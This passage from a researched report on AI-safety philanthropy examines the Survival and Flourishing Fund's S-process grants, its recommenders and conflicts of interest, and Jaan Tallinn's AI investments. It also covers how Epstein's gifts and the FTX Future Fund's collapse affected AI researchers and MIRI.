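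| FAR AI, a safety research group | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

MIRI and PIBBSS got nearly all their money from the Freedom Track, so they seem to be real cases of enthusiasts getting their way. The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence, because once an enthusiast has given an applicant a million dollars, the next dollar is worth less on every curve, including the average one. The synthetic adviser might have given MIRI something if the Freedom Track had not funded it first.

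The Fairness and Freedom Tracks had equal numbers of recommenders and the same estimated budget of $2 million to $4 million, but the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million and the Fairness Track $1.8 million. Tallinn's opinion of the recommenders probably explains part of this gap, but the Fairness Track's members may also have seen fewer applicants they wanted to support. Inviting people with different views does not guarantee them much influence if the donor decides afterwards how much weight to give each one.

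#### Promises to match other donors

The 2025 round also let applicants take part of their award as a pledge to match outside gifts. Applicants who agreed got a boost in the calculation, because each of Tallinn's dollars would bring in money from someone else. MIRI took most of its award as a matching pledge. About $9.7 million of that year's recommendations, or 28 percent, depended on a match.

Tallinn called this an experiment to make applicants raise money more widely, since competition for the fund had become "ridiculously" strong. Matching could also make them less dependent on him. But it favours organisations that already have supporters, and a lone theorist may find it much easier to find Ben than to find many small donors.

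### How much the fund has given

According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site that kept a copy of the fund's home page from February 2026, the fund's grants from 2019 to 2025 totaled $152 million. The figures below cover different things, so they do not add up to that sum.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About $2 million | The grant that started the fund |
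| 2021 | $9.6 million | The second of two rounds |
| 2024 | $51 million | All of Tallinn's grants, inside and outside the fund |
| 2025 | $34.92 million | The yearly round, with Tallinn as the donor |
| 2026 | $63.64 million | The main round, with Tallinn and Moskovitz as donors |

In 2021, money was easier to find than good projects. Any one recommender with control of the whole $9.6 million would have returned some of it. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi (2024) recalls that he saw few great opportunities in 2021 but found many when he served as a recommender again three years later.

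The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14 million to $28 million. It lists 115 grants from the round, 70 of them funded by both Moskovitz and Tallinn. The grants total about $29.0 million from Moskovitz and $25.1 million from Tallinn, plus $9.0 million that Tallinn will pay only if other people give too. Including that conditional money, the total is more than twice the upper estimate, and Tallinn's share alone exceeds $28 million.

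Nearly all the grants are for general support, and they cover a much wider range of work than research on superhuman AI.

| Recipient in 2026 | What it does | Amount, including matching promises |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs LessWrong | $3.68 million |
| METR | Tests what AI systems can do | $2.20 million |
| SecureBio and SecureDNA | Work to prevent engineered pandemics | $1.62 million |
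| PauseAI Global | Campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development | $1.50 million |
| Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation | Research on reversing ageing | $1.36 million |
| Foresight Institute | Supports research on advanced technology | $1.11 million |
| Tarbell Center | Supports journalism about AI | $0.81 million |
| ALLFED | Plans how to feed people after a global disaster | $0.67 million |

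The Foresight Institute's award is nearly three times what the institute spent in all of 1997. Smaller grants went to a conference on category theory, a branch of mathematics, and to an institute that studies family life. A committee that needed a majority for every choice would probably have funded a less varied group.

### Complaints from inside

*SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 blog post by one of that year's recommenders, criticises how the fund runs the S-process. Organisers had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. The author read no application in full, and colleagues often relied on AI summaries. Applicants had to complete an unusually long form and wait five months for an answer.

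The author also doubted that the curves always expressed what people believed. One experienced recommender's first set implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. When the author objected, the recommender raised the limit for some applicants. Another member of the round, who suspected this was about them, replied that the figure had made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the post. Inaccurate curves matter more than slow software because the program can divide the money sensibly only if the curves are right, and few recommenders had experience making grants.

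A member of the fund's staff corrected several details. Recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, but needed to form opinions on only 50. Speculation grants had already provided more than $8 million that April and May to groups that could not wait. The staff member also argued that a shorter form would attract more careless applications. The author still thought the fund did substantially more good than harm, and guessed that its choices achieved over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

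In a companion post, *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, the same recommender wrote that, unlike the staff of an ordinary foundation, a recommender who serves for a few months cannot follow a recipient for years, negotiate in private or promise future support. One reader added that such a person cannot decide that a field ought to exist and then recruit people to build it, as the Rockefeller Foundation did with molecular biology.

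Habryka replied that a foundation's employees share a reputation, so they have reason to protect one another and appear united to the donor. Recommenders with different views, he argued, criticise each other's choices in front of the donor. Habryka is now building a rival version of the system, which he discusses with Austin Chen in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*.

### A small circle

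Many of the people who give advice, receive grants and build the system know one another. Habryka helped design the S-process, served as a recommender in 2021 and runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which received the largest total in 2026. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, were recommenders in 2025, when MIRI was among the largest recipients.

Under the fund's rules in 2021, recommenders declared their conflicts of interest and the others voted on them. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not fund it or otherwise join the discussion. One recommender had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone and believed that it received noticeably less as a result. In 2025, Bourgon and Soares belonged to the Main Track, which provided only 3 percent of MIRI's award, so there is no sign in the figures that they steered money to their own organisation. But evaluators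 who may one day apply to each other for money could still find it hard to be harsh.

Friendship also saves time, because a recommender with a hundred applications to consider will often trust a familiar name or the word of a friend who knows the applicant. In the second round of 2021, most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, although the fund has no formal connection to the movement.

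Tallinn has partly explained how the circle formed. When he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, apart from a few people in Oxford, so he found his collaborators there. He has tried to widen the group by choosing recommenders partly at random and by adding the Fairness and Freedom Tracks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names the writer Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd, both well known in effective altruism, but also Irene Solaiman, who works on the social effects of AI. Three to six recommenders usually return from earlier rounds, which brings useful experience but leaves fewer places for newcomers.

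### Owning shares in the companies he worries about

Tallinn also invests in companies that build the technology he fears. He was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board before Google bought it in 2014. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, according to Longterm Wiki. Moskovitz invested in the same round. Longterm Wiki's rough estimate of Tallinn's net worth is between $3 billion and $10 billion or more, a wide range that mainly reflects how little outsiders know about the value of his holdings.

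The case for such investments is that a worried shareholder replaces an indifferent one and may have some influence over safety. If the shares rise, the profit can also pay for research. The case against them is that early money helps a company to exist at all, and another strong competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Later investors, who put in billions, may also have far more say than a shareholder with a small stake.

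The investments could also influence Tallinn's giving, though he seems willing to fund work that could make him poorer. Assuming he has kept his Anthropic shares, he would lose money if governments stopped companies from training more powerful systems. His share of the 2026 grant to PauseAI Global, which wants governments to do this, was $1,017,000. He has also supported MIRI, which has campaigned against the whole industry, and METR, which tests the companies' models.

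The recommenders provide some separation between Tallinn's shares and his grants, because they propose the recipients and the list of awards is public. But Tallinn helps choose the recommenders, decides how much weight each one gets and can change the result. The fund has recently tried to limit how much of its money goes to advocacy, which could include many of the companies' critics. Nothing suggests that Tallinn's investments are the reason, and PauseAI still received its grant.

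Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another's security before they release new models. If this succeeds, the companies he has invested in may have to let competitors inspect their security.

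## Donors who brought disgrace or sudden loss: Jeffrey Epstein and Sam Bankman-Fried

An organisation funded by a few donors depends on them keeping their money and reputations. Jeffrey Epstein, a financier, gave modest sums to AI researchers over about fifteen years, most of the money after his conviction for a sex offence involving a minor. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, backed a fund that aimed to give away up to $1 billion in 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

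### Who received Epstein's money

In 2008 Epstein pleaded guilty in Florida to two felonies, including procuring a person under 18 for prostitution, and served 13 months in jail. Federal prosecutors charged him with sex trafficking in July 2019, and he died in custody the next month. His gifts to science became a scandal, and universities began to search their records for them.

MIT commissioned one of the most thorough searches. In *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, Braceras, Chunias and Martin (2020), three partners at the law firm Goodwin Procter, drew on interviews with 59 people and more than 610,000 emails and other documents. They found ten gifts totalling $850,000, nine of them made after Epstein's conviction. Of this money, $400,000 supported two AI researchers. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, received $100,000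 for his work in 2002. The MIT Media Lab received $300,000 in 2013 and 2014 for Joscha Bach, whom Epstein had introduced to the lab's director, Joi Ito. The lab hired Bach in large part because Epstein was subsidising the cost.

BuzzFeed News reported in 2019 that one of Epstein's foundations had given the Singularity Institute $50,000 in 2009. Humanity+, a transhumanist group whose directors included Ben Goertzel, received $20,000 in 2010. Goertzel later published his own list, which he reconstructed mostly from emails that the US government had released.

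| Recipient | Amount | When | Before or after the conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's fellowship at the University of New Mexico | About $100,000 | 2001 | Before |
| Minsky at MIT | $100,000 | 2002 | Before |
| Singularity Institute | $50,000 | 2009 | After |
| Humanity+ | $20,000 | 2010 | After |
| Goertzel's later projects | About $260,000 | 2009 to 2016 | After |
| Bach at the MIT Media Lab | $300,000 | 2013 to 2014 | After |

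Some of these sums may overlap, because Goertzel received part of his money through other organisations. For example, he recalls receiving about $50,000 in 2009 for writing a book, which could be the same $50,000 that went to the Singularity Institute. Excluding the sums for the institute and Humanity+, the total is $760,000, and about 74 percent of it came after the conviction.

Goertzel's summary of his funding understates the gifts he received after Epstein's sentencing. He put them at about $100,000 of a $360,000 total, but the amounts he lists from 2009 onwards add up to $260,000.

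Mycroft reviewed nearly 800 pages of the released files for the South China Morning Post article *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million*. He found that Epstein committed at least $113,000 between 2010 and 2015 to help Goertzel's OpenCog project get its Hong Kong grants. If private money always made up a tenth of the funding, as it did for the robot project, the private share was about $127,000, and Epstein's gifts could have covered most of it. Mycroft found no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

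### Why researchers accepted

Goertzel was short of money when he met Epstein in 2001, and Epstein asked deeper questions about his work than most potential funders did. After his conviction, Epstein told Goertzel that political enemies had framed him, and Goertzel believed this without looking into it. In 2015, when the allegations were back in the news and Goertzel was seeking another $25,000, he wrote Epstein a sympathetic email that he now regrets.

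Goertzel was also reassured because Minsky and the linguist Noam Chomsky still accepted Epstein, so he assumed that nothing could be badly wrong. He calls this "status by association". Each recipient could take the earlier ones as a sign that somebody had checked the donor, and then reassure the next one, although nobody had checked.

Goertzel said in an interview for the Vashon Beachcomber's *After Epstein* (2026) that Epstein's gifts to scientists had "essentially no connection" with his abuse. This is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's written account, in which he regrets unknowingly being part of Epstein's "reputational facade".

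### MIT's compromise

The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd received two gifts of $50,000 from Epstein in 2012 and deliberately did not tell the university about Epstein's criminal record. Epstein saw the gifts as a test of whether MIT would take his money, according to MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein*. In 2013, three MIT vice presidents learned about his gifts to the Media Lab and his conviction, and had to decide what to do.

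Some people had advised Ito to accept, arguing that society is better off if money from bad sources goes to good uses. The vice presidents worried that Epstein would use the gifts to repair his reputation, so they decided to take the money as long as the gifts stayed fairly small and nobody publicised them.

The plan relied on Epstein keeping quiet, but he repeatedly did not. He also visited the campus at least nine times without the vice presidents' knowledge. Employees who knew about the gifts tried to warn their superiors, without success. People outside could not object because they did not know about the gifts. When the story came out in 2019, the secrecy made the gifts look worse.

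Ito resigned, and MIT put Lloyd on paid leave. MIT promised to give $850,000, the full amount it had received from Epstein, to charities that help survivors of sexual abuse. It had already spent the money on research, so it ended up paying for that research itself, as well as a four-month investigation.

Harvard received far more from Epstein, $9.18 million, but all of it before his conviction. According to Harvard Magazine's *Jeffrey Epstein’s Extensive Harvard Reach*, the university's president refused further gifts in 2008. A dean refused again in 2013, when some faculty members wanted the money. Harvard was so rich that it lost little by refusing.

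### The emails of October 2016

A law passed in November 2025 required the U.S. government to publish its files on Epstein. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Letter to Congress* (2026) accompanied a large release on 30 January. The files include an exchange between Epstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky about MIRI. Two unofficial websites have copies of Yudkowsky's first reply with the same text and reference number. One site labels it as part of Data Set 9, a batch listed in the department's *Epstein Library*.

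The exchange began on 19 October 2016 with *What MIRI does, and why*, a long introduction to MIRI's research that Yudkowsky (2016) had written for "a hedgefundish person who asked for more reading". At the end, Yudkowsky reported that MIRI expected to spend $1.6 million that year and, with 12 days left in its annual appeal, had raised $257,000 of the $750,000 it wanted.

Epstein asked when the appeal had begun. Yudkowsky consulted Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, and replied the next day that it had started on 16 September. He thought autumn might have been a bad time to ask for money. He also worried that donors had heard about Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant and decided that MIRI needed less from them.

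Epstein then asked whether Yudkowsky had been "clearing my name" with Soares. In another email titled *What MIRI does, and why*, Yudkowsky answered that he was not sure what Epstein meant. He wrote that Soares knew who Epstein was, and that he had consulted Soares because he was about to share unpublished information and speculation.

These emails contain no offer of money or sign of a payment, and they do not show what either MIRI employee knew about Epstein's crimes at the time. Charities normally answer questions from possible donors, and doing so is not evidence of wrongdoing.

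Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in 2019 that Epstein had approached MIRI in 2016 and that MIRI had decided not to pursue the option. Yudkowsky has since given a fuller account, based partly on what colleagues told him. He said Epstein spoke to him during the appeal and then offered $300,000, and MIRI looked into Epstein's background and turned him down. If this is right, MIRI refused a sum equal to 61 percent of what the appeal still needed on 19 October.

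Yudkowsky also said that the $50,000 from 2009 was for an open-source project. The institute had let the project use its charitable status to accept tax-deductible gifts, and he said nobody at the institute noticed the donor's name. He added that he was writing from memory and that MIRI had not approved his statement.

### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried was the best-known donor in the effective altruism movement. He funded work to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work to make AI safer, mainly through the Future Fund. The fund opened in February 2022 and planned to distribute at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, by the end of the year, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*. Nick Beckstead, Holden Karnofsky's former housemate, ran it with four colleagues.

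The fund's team of five made about $100 million in grants in nine months. Letting outside people recommend grants helped them move so quickly.

In early November, FTX could not pay customers who tried to withdraw their money, because it had passed billions of dollars of customer deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, quotes their open letter, in which they said they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants.

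People had relied on those promises when hiring staff or leaving jobs, and some had to find another funder within weeks. Open Philanthropy invited affected groups to apply for funding, which helped them but made the field even more dependent on its grants.

#### Money the estate wanted back

Groups that had already received their grants could also lose the money. When an American company goes bankrupt, those managing its estate can demand back money it gave away while insolvent during the previous two years, and sometimes earlier under state law, because that money should have gone to its creditors. A supplier who sold the company something in good faith at a fair price can usually keep the payment, but a charity normally gives its donor nothing in exchange. The Future Fund had existed for only nine months, so all its grants were recent enough for the estate to challenge.

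Suppose a research group received a $600,000 grant and has spent $450,000 of it as agreed. It still has the other $150,000, plus $250,000 in savings from other donors. If the estate recovers the full grant, the group is $200,000 short and may have to close. If the estate settles for half, the group keeps $100,000. Repayment would be much easier for a group that had spent little of its grant than for one that had spent it quickly, as the fund wanted.

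Effective Ventures, the parent body of several effective altruism charities, reached the best-known settlement. In late 2023 it agreed to pay the FTX bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the full amount its British and American charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. There seems to be no complete public list of what other recipients repaid.

### Disgrace and insolvency

Epstein's recipients got his money and could legally keep it, but the association damaged them years later, however little he had given. MIRI still had to answer questions in 2026 about the $50,000 it received from Epstein in 2009, roughly a tenth of what the institute was spending each year by 2011. When FTX collapsed, its grantees lost funding almost overnight, and those with larger grants lost more. Limiting any one donor to a tenth of the budget would therefore have protected a group well against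 Bankman-Fried but hardly at all against Epstein.

Epstein's crimes were also easier for recipients to discover than Bankman-Fried's. Epstein's conviction was public, and *Why three scientists said no to Epstein* (Mervis, 2026) lists a web search among the warning signs for scientists who refused him. A search for Bankman-Fried in early 2022 would have found admiring profiles. Professional investors with access to FTX's managers had missed the shortfall in its accounts, so a small charity had little chance of finding it.

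### What the safeguards cost

Checking a donor's name can take an hour or less. A charity with 1,000 donors a year would need about half of one employee's time to check them all, so most charities check only the largest gifts. Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, told Michigan Public's *Philanthropy in science has little oversight. Jeffrey Epstein exploited that* (2026) that big universities often do the same. Epstein's gifts were often too small to prompt a check. Goertzel's list includes $2,000 for a videographer and $3,000 for drinks and snacks at a conference.

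A recipient may also not know who is behind a gift. In 2011, the University of British Columbia's American foundation took $25,000 from a body called Enhanced Education. The university told BuzzFeed News that it would have refused the money if it had known that Epstein was behind it. Epstein also claimed to have arranged gifts to the Media Lab of $2 million from Bill Gates and $5 million from the investor Leon Black. Gates denies this, and investigators found no evidence that either man had passed on Epstein's money, but the investigators could not reach Black's representatives. Axios' *MIT investigation reveals Epstein-related loophole* (2020) points out that routing money through another donor would be an easy way around any new policy.

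Yudkowsky does not think charities should routinely investigate donors. He argues that it takes up managers' time, that donors like Epstein are rare, and that the police can do this work more efficiently than thousands of separate charities. This is a fair argument against fully investigating everyone who gives $100, but a weaker one against a quick search for anyone who gives $10,000. It also does not apply when the police have already done their work, as they had with Epstein by 2008. By Yudkowsky's account, MIRI looked into Epstein in 2016 once a large gift was on offer, which was a sensible middle course.

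Someone still has to decide what to do with the results. ProPublica (2019) said that such questions need case-by-case discussion more than hard rules. Its example was the Sackler family, whose wing at New York's Metropolitan Museum opened in 1978, 18 years before the family's company began to sell the painkiller OxyContin. No check in 1978 could have found that problem. But a policy can settle in advance who may refuse a gift, so that the person who raised the money does not decide alone.

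An intermediary can take over some of the risk that a donor brings. MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020) noted that Open Philanthropy had dropped Ben Delo as a partner. MIRI did not have to judge him or replace his money, but this protection made it more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

Reserves protect a group when a donor cannot pay. But if a donor goes bankrupt, the group may have to hand over grants it has saved to the donor's creditors, so reserves are safest when the money comes from someone else. A group with an annual budget of $500,000 would need $1 million in the bank to cover the full two years. A young organisation could save that much only by delaying the research its donors are paying for, and some donors would rather give to a group that appears to need the money.

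A group with several funders can refuse one donor or lose another without closing. But it also has to write more applications and reports, which takes time away from research, and a group with only one offer doesn't have this option. MIRI had just received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy when it turned Epstein down, whereas in 2001 Goertzel's company had just failed and he had rent to pay.
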